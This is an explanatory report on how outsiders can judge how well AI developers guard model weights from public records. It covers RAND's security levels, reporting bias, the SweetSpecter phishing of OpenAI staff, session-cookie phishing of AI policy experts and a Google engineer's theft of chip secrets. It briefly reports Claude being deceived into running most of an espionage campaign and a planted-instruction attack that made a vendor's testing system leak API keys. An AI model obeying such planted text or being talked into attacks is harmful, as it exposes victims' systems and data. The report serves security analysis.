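# Inferring AI Developers' Security from Known Attacks and Threat Intelligence

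## What outsiders can observe about an AI developer's security

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and store them as files on computers they own or rent. Hostile governments have reason to want those files, so other governments, customers and researchers would like to know how well the companies guard them. The companies do not open their defences to inspection, partly because a full description would help attackers. Outsiders have only a scattered public record of blocked attacks, prosecuted employees and occasional break-ins uncovered by newspapers. They try to infer the strength of the defences from this record, which requires some understanding of how cases get into it.

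### Model weights

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model gives good output. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its report *Securing AI Model Weights* on the weights because they capture the results of all the costly work of building a model in one digital object. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At the time, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 750 words. A thief who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but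 RAND considers that harder to keep secret than the weights and thinks an attacker might infer it from them.

A government that stole a model's weights could gain more than money. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, a rival that stole weights could erase years of technological advantage. It could also remove the model's safeguards, since many of them are in the weights themselves. A state running its own copy would also avoid leaving its questions in the developer's logs, as it would if it used the developer's paid service. Weights can even reveal some of the research behind them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report. Most of that know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, though, and someone can pass on some of it in one conversation.

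A thief who steals model weights copies a file and leaves the original in place. Once the copy is on another government's computers, the developer cannot delete it, alter it or find out how many further copies exist. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers also lose control of weights they publish on purpose. By 2024, developers had already lost control of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second. RAND cited press reports of leaks involving a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These were leaks rather than state break-ins, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

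The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which helps the defender because a transfer of that size takes time and can show up in monitoring. The scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses this and is meant to lengthen secret copying from minutes or hours to days or years.

### The RAND security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defined a security level (SL) for each class as the protection a system needs to stop attackers in that class.

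| Level | Attack it should stop | Who might mount it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; better ones firing at everybody at once |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Many lone professionals; capable groups with little interest in this target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies; the top nations can run more than 100 such operations a year |
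| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The most capable states, on the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND's classes of attacker differ widely in skill, time and money. The first is comparable to one person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000. The second is comparable to one broadly capable person with several weeks and $10,000, and the third to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. RAND also puts insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse the access their work gives them, in the third class because they already have access, though they have much less money and skill.

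SL4 and SL5 cover defence against state attackers, the hacking or espionage groups that work for a government or with its backing. A developer at SL3 therefore has a reasonable defence against criminals and its own staff but no assurance against an intelligence agency. In December 2026 the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). The developers themselves do not publish their levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered a personal estimate.

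Ratings at the upper security levels depend heavily on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's own wording is also more cautious at the higher levels, where an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND's example system has two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and in 2024 its researchers judged SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's later report *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that operators could already build heavily isolated facilities for running models with proven technology, if they accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted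 physical access. RAND intended the levels as a way to calibrate, not as a standard, though *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a step towards making SL5 one.

The levels draw on a list of 38 routes by which an attacker could reach the weights, from guessed passwords and bribed staff to an armed break-in. For each route, RAND looked for a case in which somebody had used it successfully against a real system. Where RAND found none, it kept the route only if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public. The list includes hundreds of real examples. In one, an attacker entered LastPass, a password-manager company, through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. In another, an attacker infected the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky,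 a security firm, with spyware.

These cases show that the attack routes have worked against some targets, but not that a given route would work at Anthropic. When the only evidence for a route is testimony, outsiders have to take it on trust. Such routes matter most for state attackers, since RAND found eight routes that are probably closed to criminal syndicates and less capable attackers but probably open to more capable ones.

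### From an attack to a public report

Before an outsider can read about an attack, an attacker has to pick a target and make an attempt. Whether the attempt succeeds or fails, someone then has to notice it, and someone who knows about it has to tell the public.

Attackers choose targets largely for what those targets hold, so a company with valuable weights can expect attacks however good its defences are. RAND estimates how feasible each attack route is for a single operation, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with the number of attempts. If each of forty independent attempts has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent.

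Whether anyone notices an attack depends on what the attacker wants. Criminals who lock up a company's files reveal themselves to demand payment, while spies try to stay hidden. According to RAND, most intrusions by the kind of advanced groups that states run persist for years before discovery, an interval that security specialists call dwell time. Failed attempts can also go unnoticed, as when a mail filter blocks a message and the only trace is a log entry that nobody reads.

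To see how this affects the record, suppose criminals attempt 60 attacks on AI developers in a year and state attackers attempt 40.

| Kind of attempt | Made | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal, failed | 54 | 40 | 4 |
| Criminal, succeeded | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| State, failed | 30 | 15 | 2 |
| State, succeeded | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 12 |

The public learns of 12 attempts in 100. Criminals account for nine of the 12, so they seem to outnumber states three to one, when the true ratio is three to two. Five of the six successful criminal break-ins become public, but only one of the ten by states does. Of the other nine state break-ins, six went unnoticed, and in three the victim noticed and kept quiet. A stricter disclosure law could reveal those three at most. Only better detection can reveal the other six, but a developer that begins to catch more intruders will look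 from outside as if it suffers more break-ins.

The numbers are made up, but there is evidence for the pattern. Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, added the date of each attack and of its first media report to datasets of attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). He found that the delay between the two dates depended on whether the attacker was a state, and on whether the attack copied secrets, altered data or knocked a system out of service. He argues that unreported attacks probably resemble the ones that took longest to surface, so they are least likely to be the work of non-state attackers or attempts to knock something offline. By that reasoning, a government's theft of model weights is among the attacks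 most likely to go unreported.

Oppenheimer's data concern governments, and companies may notice and disclose attacks on a different schedule. The slow reporting of some attacks suggests that others are never reported, but this is an inference, and nobody has a sample of the unreported cases to check. It is consistent with RAND's interviews, in which many national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

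Delay also distorts comparisons over time. Data breaches are taking longer and longer to surface, according to BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*. The latest year or two will therefore nearly always appear to have had fewer breaches than they did, and an outsider who compares this year's record with that of three years ago may mistake the lag for an improvement.

### Who publishes, and why

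Much of what outsiders know comes from threat reports, in which a company or agency describes hostile activity it has observed. Security firms write many of these reports, and naming a feared hacking group is good publicity. *A tale of two cybers* (2020) examined a dataset of public reporting by private firms and independent research centres, and found that commercial reporting "functions as much as advertising as intelligence". Firms study a subset of all threats and publish on "a subset of the subset", favouring sophisticated attackers and prominent victims over threats to civil society groups that cannot pay for protection.

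Security firms' threat reports probably neglect AI developers less than most victims, because AI developers are prominent and can pay. A paying victim can ask its security firm not to publish anything, though. Some AI developers publish their own threat reports, but they have an obvious reason to favor attacks they stopped.

Prosecutors publish because a criminal case needs a public charge and because they hope to deter other offenders. They need a defendant they can reach, who is far more often an employee living in the country than a foreign intelligence officer. Journalists want exclusive stories and usually depend on an insider who is willing to talk, so a theft that no one inside has noticed gives them nothing to report. Government agencies issue advisories so that defenders will fix a flaw or look for an intruder, and they withhold anything that would reveal how they learned of the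 problem.

Company filings come closest to mandatory disclosure of security incidents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires firms to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. Because the deadline depends on the company's own determination, an undetected intrusion does not trigger it. Critics argue that such deadlines can expose weaknesses before a firm has fixed them, and *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* examines whether firms respond by shading or delaying what they disclose. The rule does not cover most privately held developers.

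### Priors and likelihood ratios

Priors and likelihood ratios help in weighing a record like this. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior, expressed as odds, by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic the evidence sounds.

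Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts, illustrates this with a fever. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but is weak evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause one. To add invented numbers to his example, suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a patient has flu and otherwise suspects some other infection. If 80 per cent of flu patients and 75 per cent of the others run a fever, the ratio is about 1.07, and a fever raises the doctor's estimate from 30 per cent to 31. If a swab test is positive for 80 per cent of flu patients and 4 per cent of the others, the ratio is 20, and a positive result raises the estimate from 30 per cent to 90.

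News that state hackers have targeted an AI developer is evidence of the fever kind. It sounds like a sign of weakness, but the weights are worth stealing from a well-defended company and from a careless one, so the news is about as likely in either case. (A prior has to come from somewhere too, for instance from how often states have broken into comparable firms.)

An outsider's evidence is always a report of an event, so its probability depends on every step between the attack and publication. If one successful state break-in in ten becomes public, as in the table, the chance that an outsider knows of exactly one is 33 per cent if there were five and 27 per cent if there were twenty. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so an outsider who began by thinking the two equally likely should end at 55 per cent for five and 45 per cent for twenty. Similarly, when no theft has been reported, the weight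 of that evidence depends on how likely a theft would have been to become public. Heuer asks analysts who do not see what they expected to consider whether it has not happened, is not normally observable, is being concealed, or has not been looked for.

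## The phishing emails sent to OpenAI staff in 2024

In May 2024 a hacking group posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help emailed malware to a few OpenAI employees. OpenAI described the attempt that October and said its security systems had blocked the messages. AI developers seldom publish accounts of attacks on their own staff, so this is one of the few cases where outsiders can try to infer something about a developer's defences from a failed attack.

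### The emails and the investigation

The emails were spear-phishing, deceptive messages written to get specific people to open malware or give up passwords. According to OpenAI's case study *SweetSpecter* (2024), the sender asked the employees for support and attached a compressed folder called "some problems.zip". The folder contained a Windows shortcut, a small file that starts something else when clicked. An employee who clicked it would have seen a Word document listing what looked like ChatGPT error messages. In the background, the shortcut would have unpacked and started SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan (malware that gives someone elsewhere control of the computer). The attackers could then have run commands, taken screenshots and copied files. They could also have recorded keystrokes, according to Proofpoint, an email security firm that analysed the malware.

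Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, the first account published, describes a May 2024 campaign that used SugarGh0st and an attachment with the same name. The campaign appeared to target fewer than ten people, all with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Proofpoint first observed the attachment on 8 May, and Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) dates Proofpoint's report to 16 May. OpenAI identified itself as a target nearly five months later, on 9 October. Its case study reproduces one of the emails and credits Proofpoint for the image, so both companies are almost certainly describing the same campaign.

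OpenAI learned of the emails through a tip from a "credible source" it did not name. The source's security team had seen the group sending malicious attachments to the corporate and personal email accounts of some OpenAI employees. Proofpoint is the most likely source because of the image credit, but it thanked a threat research team at Yahoo for its help, so the tip may have come from Yahoo. After the tip, OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts.

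OpenAI also examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. The account holders had asked ChatGPT how to find systems still exposed to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and how to attack a prominent car manufacturer's infrastructure. They had also asked which themes would interest government employees, and how to name attachments so that filters would not block them. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that its models had given the operators nothing they could not have found in public sources.

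OpenAI is less clear about the personal accounts. In its case study, it says in one place that its controls kept the emails from reaching corporate accounts, and in another that its security mechanisms blocked them "before they reached employee inboxes", which could include personal inboxes. But a company's mail filter does not handle messages sent to an employee's private address with another provider. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, quoted only the narrower statement about corporate mail. OpenAI calls the attempts to compromise employee accounts "failed", and it may have learned this from the employees. The private mail providers may also have blocked the attachment, since many automatically refuse shortcut files. OpenAI does not say which of these happened, or whether anyone opened the file at home.

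### Who sent the emails

OpenAI called the group SweetSpecter and described it as a suspected China-based adversary that emerged in 2023. Earlier public reports said the group had pursued political targets in the Middle East, Africa and Asia. OpenAI believed this was the first time anyone had publicly identified an American AI company as one of the group's targets.

Proofpoint was more guarded and gave the group a provisional label because it had not observed enough of its activity. The evidence for a Chinese connection was mainly Chinese-language traces in the malware and the origins of SugarGh0st, a customised version of an old, widely available trojan that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use. Malware is weak evidence of identity when several groups may share it, and Cisco Talos, the security research group that first reported SugarGh0st in November 2023, later noted its wider adoption.

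Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. It noted that Reuters had reported on 8 May that the US government was taking further steps to limit Chinese access to the technology. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because Proofpoint first saw the attachment that same day and the attackers must have prepared it beforehand. Fiegerman notes that China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking.

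A link to the Chinese state is therefore plausible but not established. The effort behind the attack matters more for judging OpenAI's defences than who ordered it. The group sent its phishing emails from a free email account. The shortcut file was nearly identical to ones Cisco Talos had published six months earlier, including the same false timestamps, and Proofpoint did not consider the malware or its delivery technically sophisticated. On RAND's scale, the attack looks closer to the work of a lone professional (SL2) than to a standard operation by an intelligence agency (SL4), even if an intelligence agency ordered it.

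### What a blocked email can prove

Blocking an attack shows that the defences could stop that attack by that route at that time. OpenAI's mail filter blocked the emails, and an outside warning helped the company understand what they were. The emails also suggest that a group with possible state ties wanted access to OpenAI.

One way to measure the evidence is to compare a company with defences strong enough to withstand a standard state operation with one that has the ordinary security of a competent business. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30 per cent probability that OpenAI is the first kind. Both kinds have mail filters, and the attackers sent a known type of malware, so both would probably stop it. The table gives invented but reasonable probabilities for this outcome and two others.

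| What the outsider learns | Probability if defences are strong | Probability if defences are ordinary | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company blocks a known type of malware | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 32% |
| The known malware gets through | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 8% |
| The company stops an attack that uses an unknown software flaw | 50% | 5% | 10 | 81% |

The blocked emails raise the outsider's estimate from 30 per cent to 32. If the malware had got through, the estimate would have fallen to 8 per cent, so an outsider learns far more when a company fails an easy test than when it passes. The estimate would rise sharply only if OpenAI had stopped an attack that usually succeeds against ordinary companies.

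The 90 per cent figure may be too high for ordinary filters. If they stopped only 70 per cent of such emails, the ratio would be 1.4 and the outsider's estimate would end at about 38 per cent. Because a strong company can stop at most all such emails, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the share that an ordinary company stops. If ordinary filters stopped half of these emails, the ratio could be at most 2.

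It seems likely that all the emails carried the same attachment, so their number matters little. A filter that recognises the file in one message will nearly always recognise it in the others, so nine copies provide little more evidence than one. If the group sent nine messages and each were a separate test, a strong company would stop all nine 83 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 39 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 2.2.

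These calculations concern only the first line of defence. An attacker who took over an employee's computer would still have had to reach the model weights from there and copy them out unnoticed. The attack stopped at the mail filter, so it did not test the later defences. SugarGh0st is also Windows malware, so it would not have run on a Mac, and OpenAI does not say which computers the employees used.

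OpenAI's mail filter does not close off other routes of attack. It does not protect employees' home computers, and attackers entered LastPass through an employee's home computer. An attacker with a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, may not need anyone to open an attachment, and an insider does not need to send an email.

The case also does not show how many attempts went unnoticed. OpenAI's account of its investigation begins with an outside tip. Its filter had already stopped the emails, but the company does not say that anyone there had recognised them as a campaign before the tip. OpenAI may have been investigating them already and left this out. If not, neither OpenAI nor the public would have known without the tip that this group was interested in the company.

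### The case for a more favourable reading

An outsider can reasonably give OpenAI credit for what it did beyond blocking emails. It followed up on the tip, contacted the employees, traced the attackers to their ChatGPT accounts and banned the accounts. Then it published the name of the attachment, a description of the malware and a list of what the account holders had asked ChatGPT. A careless security team might have stopped after seeing that the filter had worked.

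The estimate can also include OpenAI's investigation and its publication. If a company with strong defences would investigate and publish in half of such cases, and an ordinary one in a quarter, the likelihood ratio doubles to about 2.2. The outsider's probability that OpenAI has strong defences then rises from 30 to 48 per cent. On these assumptions, the investigation is much better evidence than the blocked emails.

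The weak point is the assumption that strong companies are twice as likely to publish. OpenAI already had a team whose normal work was finding accounts that misused ChatGPT, and the company could be good at this and still guard its model weights badly. It also had reasons to publish that were unrelated to the quality of its defences, since a blocked attack is good publicity and Proofpoint had already made most of the details public. If ordinary companies would publish in 40 per cent of cases rather than 25, the combined ratio falls to about 1.4 and the outsider's estimate ends at 37 per cent. A ratio between 1.1 and 1.5 seems fair for the whole case, and 2 seems generous.

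### Attacks on developers and misuse of their models

OpenAI published the SweetSpecter case in a report that was mostly about misuse of its models. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the report, counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that had tried to use its models since the start of the year. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals ChatGPT use by CyberAv3ngers, Android malware developers* describes several of them. A group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard used ChatGPT to look up default passwords for industrial control equipment, a hacker based in Iran used it to debug Android spyware, and various networks used it to write political posts. Among the cases SC Media describes, only SweetSpecter's also involved an attack on OpenAI.

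Reports of misuse are far more common than reports of attacks on developers, and the two are easy to confuse because both describe hackers, often state hackers, and name an AI company. OpenAI publishes misuse reports regularly, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links to earlier ones from 2025. An outsider who counted these as attacks on AI developers would greatly overestimate how often such attacks become public.

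OpenAI may have disclosed the SweetSpecter case because the attackers had ChatGPT accounts, which made the case fit into a report on misuse. If a group had sent malware to OpenAI's staff but never used ChatGPT, OpenAI might not have published the attempt. This is a guess about OpenAI's choices, but it is another reason not to assume that the one published case was the only attempt.

Anthropic's best-known misuse case shows how easily the two kinds of report can be confused. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to be testing defences for legitimate cybersecurity firms.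 Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, none of them at Anthropic.

Such a report does contain some information about the developer. Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts, so it can evidently find hostile activity among its customers. But the operators had fooled Claude for long enough to get into several organisations, so the detection came late for some victims. A developer's success or failure at monitoring what customers do with a model is also a poor guide to how well it keeps intruders away from the weights.

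Misuse reports are better evidence of motive. Anthropic can ban a spy's account, but it could not cut off a government that held its own copy of the weights. The more that intelligence services rely on American models, the more reason they have to want their own copies, although these reports don't show that any service has tried to take one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including influence operations, scams, weapons development and distillation (training one model on another's answers, which copies abilities without taking weights). The most prominent spying case involves a Russian-speaking group whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group used Claude to write and repair malware, run phishing campaigns and sort stolen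 data. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations that it had targeted or planned to target, including Ukrainian government bodies and drone makers. This report is also about Anthropic's customers rather than its own security.

One case in the September report is harder to classify. A Russian-speaking criminal planted malicious instructions in the automated testing system of an AI vendor, a company that builds products on AI models. The instructions caused the system to reveal the vendor's API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the developer. In a later campaign from the same infrastructure, the criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. His stated goal was to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and he tried more than a dozen methods. According to Anthropic, every attempt failed and he never compromised its own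 systems.

The attacker was after something Anthropic was guarding, so this case belongs with SweetSpecter more than with the misuse cases. It is somewhat stronger evidence than a blocked email because he kept trying different routes. But he was a criminal working for money, not an intelligence agency, and he wanted to use an unreleased model, which is easier than stealing its weights. His success against the vendor also shows that a developer's exposure includes companies whose defences it does not control.

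### Approaches to people around the developers

In October 2026, Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) described another suspected Chinese group, which it calls TA419, that targeted people who work on AI policy rather than people who build AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*, the group has tried since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

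In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) reports that the sender asked for feedback on the military's use of Claude, which was highly controversial at the time. From July the group posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science and technology office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. It invited people to join an AI policy committee that did not exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls.

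The group was more patient than SweetSpecter. Its first message contained only an invitation. If the target replied, the group sent a link that led, through several other websites, to a fake Microsoft sign-in page. The page relayed what the victim typed to the real Microsoft service and sent back Microsoft's responses, so the sign-in worked normally, including the one-time code used as a second check. During the sign-in, the attackers copied the session cookie, a small file that Microsoft uses to recognize a user who has already signed in. With it they could open the victim's account without the password or another code.

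Proofpoint based its attribution on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Proofpoint did not directly link the group to the Chinese government, Otto notes, and it did not say whether anyone had lost control of an account. The recent campaign involved fewer than ten people, which Proofpoint thought suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

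These emails provide almost no evidence about how well Anthropic protects its models. Anyone can put an Anthropic employee's name on a message to a think tank, whether Anthropic's security is excellent or poor, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The message never passes through Anthropic's mail filter, and the company may not learn of it unless the recipient asks the real employee.

A developer's security can still depend on people outside the company. Policy experts correspond with staff at AI companies, and their mailboxes may contain unpublished plans, contact details and records of who trusts whom. An attacker who took over a real expert's account could write to a developer's employee from an address the employee already knew, which would be far more convincing than the free email account SweetSpecter used. There is no public evidence that TA419 did this or intended to. But a developer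 that relies only on its own filters has no protection against a break-in at another organisation.

The 2024 emails also look dated compared with TA419's. OpenAI's filter could stop SweetSpecter's emails because the malware was attached to them. An invitation with no link or attachment gives a filter much less to recognise, and by the time the harmful link arrives, the target is already in a conversation. Mascellino reports that Proofpoint advised organisations to adopt passkeys, a sign-in method that works only on the genuine website and so defeats a false page. Proofpoint also advised experts to verify unexpected approaches through a separate channel. Alex Engler, a former White House official who received one of the Parker emails, told Reuters that the message "felt slightly, nebulously off", and he discovered the impostor after checking with others in his field.

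## The Google engineer who took AI chip secrets

OpenAI's mail filter blocked the 2024 phishing emails, but an employee who wants to steal documents doesn't have to get through a mail filter. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent almost a year copying confidential documents about the supercomputers on which Google trains its AI models, while arranging to lead start-ups in China. Google found out in December 2023, about 19 months after the copying began. Because prosecutors had to prove the theft in court, the case made public much more detail about Google's internal controls than companies normally give.

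### The copying and the start-ups

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres. He helped improve the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that many companies use to train AI models, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about hardware and software. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading such documents to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022. Within a month, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month.

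Ding spent the following winter in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips, which was close to his work at Google. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the Justice Department's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He did not tell Google about either company.

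The table sets his actions beside what Google knew at the time, as far as the court papers reveal it.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Began uploading documents to a first personal account | Logged his network activity, but did not notice the uploads |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors | Unclear |
| 2 May 2023 | Made the last upload to the first account | Still unaware |
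| 24 November 2023 | Presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive | Unaware until 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second personal account, from China | Noticed by 8 December |
| 8 December 2023 | Signed a statement that he had deleted everything | Unaware of the earlier uploads and of both companies |
| 14 December 2023 | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Unaware |
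| 26 December 2023 | Resigned | Told by email |
| 29 December 2023 | | Learned of the Beijing presentation, cut off his access and found the earlier uploads |

The first upload was 587 days, or just over 19 months, before 29 December 2023. The Justice Department usually dates the theft from May 2022 to April 2023 because the charges cover copying up to 17 April, although the uploads continued for another two weeks.

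### What he took

Published figures for the size of the theft range from 500 files to 14,000 pages, partly because investigators kept finding more and partly because the figures measure different things. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) alleged the theft of more than 500 confidential files, and the 2025 charges raised this to more than 1,000. Prosecutors eventually put the total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Much of this material was confidential but not legally a trade secret. Prosecutors claimed 105 documents as trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported, and those are presumably the "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's announcement.

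The charges cover seven categories of trade secrets. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designs for its own AI work: the chip's internal specifications, the design of the machines that hold many TPUs, and the software that coordinates them. Two cover the equivalent machines and software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company. The last two cover the hardware and software of a network card that Google designed to move data quickly between machines.

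None of the seven categories includes model weights, and Ding was not charged with taking any. He took documents on how to build and run the equipment that trains models. Prosecutors argued that the documents would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, but they would not have given him a copy of Gemini, Google's own model. They could conceivably help someone else plan a theft of weights, since they describe the software that runs the data centres where Google trains and serves its models. There is no public evidence that anyone has used them this way.

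### How Google missed the copying and then found it

Google used data loss prevention software, which detects files leaving a company, to monitor and log certain transfers. It also logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and human analysts searched login and building-entry records for suspicious behaviour. One alarm, the "Impossible Location Signal", alerted the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the employee's account was in use from another.

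Ding avoided the first of these controls without much technical skill. He copied the contents of the original files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes into new documents and uploaded those. According to the indictment, this helped him evade immediate detection, though prosecutors did not explain why. The new documents had probably lost any labels the software used to identify the originals as confidential. He also uploaded them to an account on Google's own cloud service, which may have stood out less than a competitor's would have.

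His five months in China are harder to explain. Google automatically limited the network access of employees who travelled there and told staff to report remote work abroad. Prosecutors did not state whether Google knew about the trip or whether he uploaded anything during it. If Google knew, his long stay in a country on its restricted list did not lead anyone to check his file transfers.

In December 2023, while he was in China again, a colleague scanned his badge at his American office on three days to make it look as though he was there. The scans could have exposed him, because the Impossible Location Signal is designed to detect combinations like a badge scan in California and a login from China. The court papers don't mention any such alert. Google learned of the scans when investigators watched camera footage from the building's entrance around 29 December.

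By then Google had already noticed the upload of 2 December, within six days, and an investigator had questioned him. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. Google had him sign a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed every copy. He kept his network access for another three weeks. According to the Justice Department, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did it after signing the statement.

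He was finally exposed when Google learned, around 29 December, that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at the Beijing investor conference. Prosecutors did not explain how Google found out. The company then locked his laptop remotely, searched the history of his network activity and found the uploads that had begun in May 2022. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

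### The verdict and its partial reversal

Reports conflict on how the case ended, mostly because the outcome changed after the trial. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after deliberating for three hours.

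Theft of trade secrets is economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent connected with one. Hoping to profit in another country is not enough. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Shanghai talent programme, a state scheme that rewards people for bringing expertise to China. In the application, he wrote that his product would help China reach international standards in computing power. Prosecutors also showed that Zhisuan had planned to sell services to state bodies.

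In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria let the espionage counts go to trial but called the idea that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself "dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. After the verdict, he pointed out that the evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came from September 2023 onwards, while the charged thefts ended that April. Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan as early as 2022, and that his download in December 2023 continued the same crime. Chhabria doubted that they had ever presented the download to the jury as a theft.

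In late June 2026 the judge refused Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence and upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

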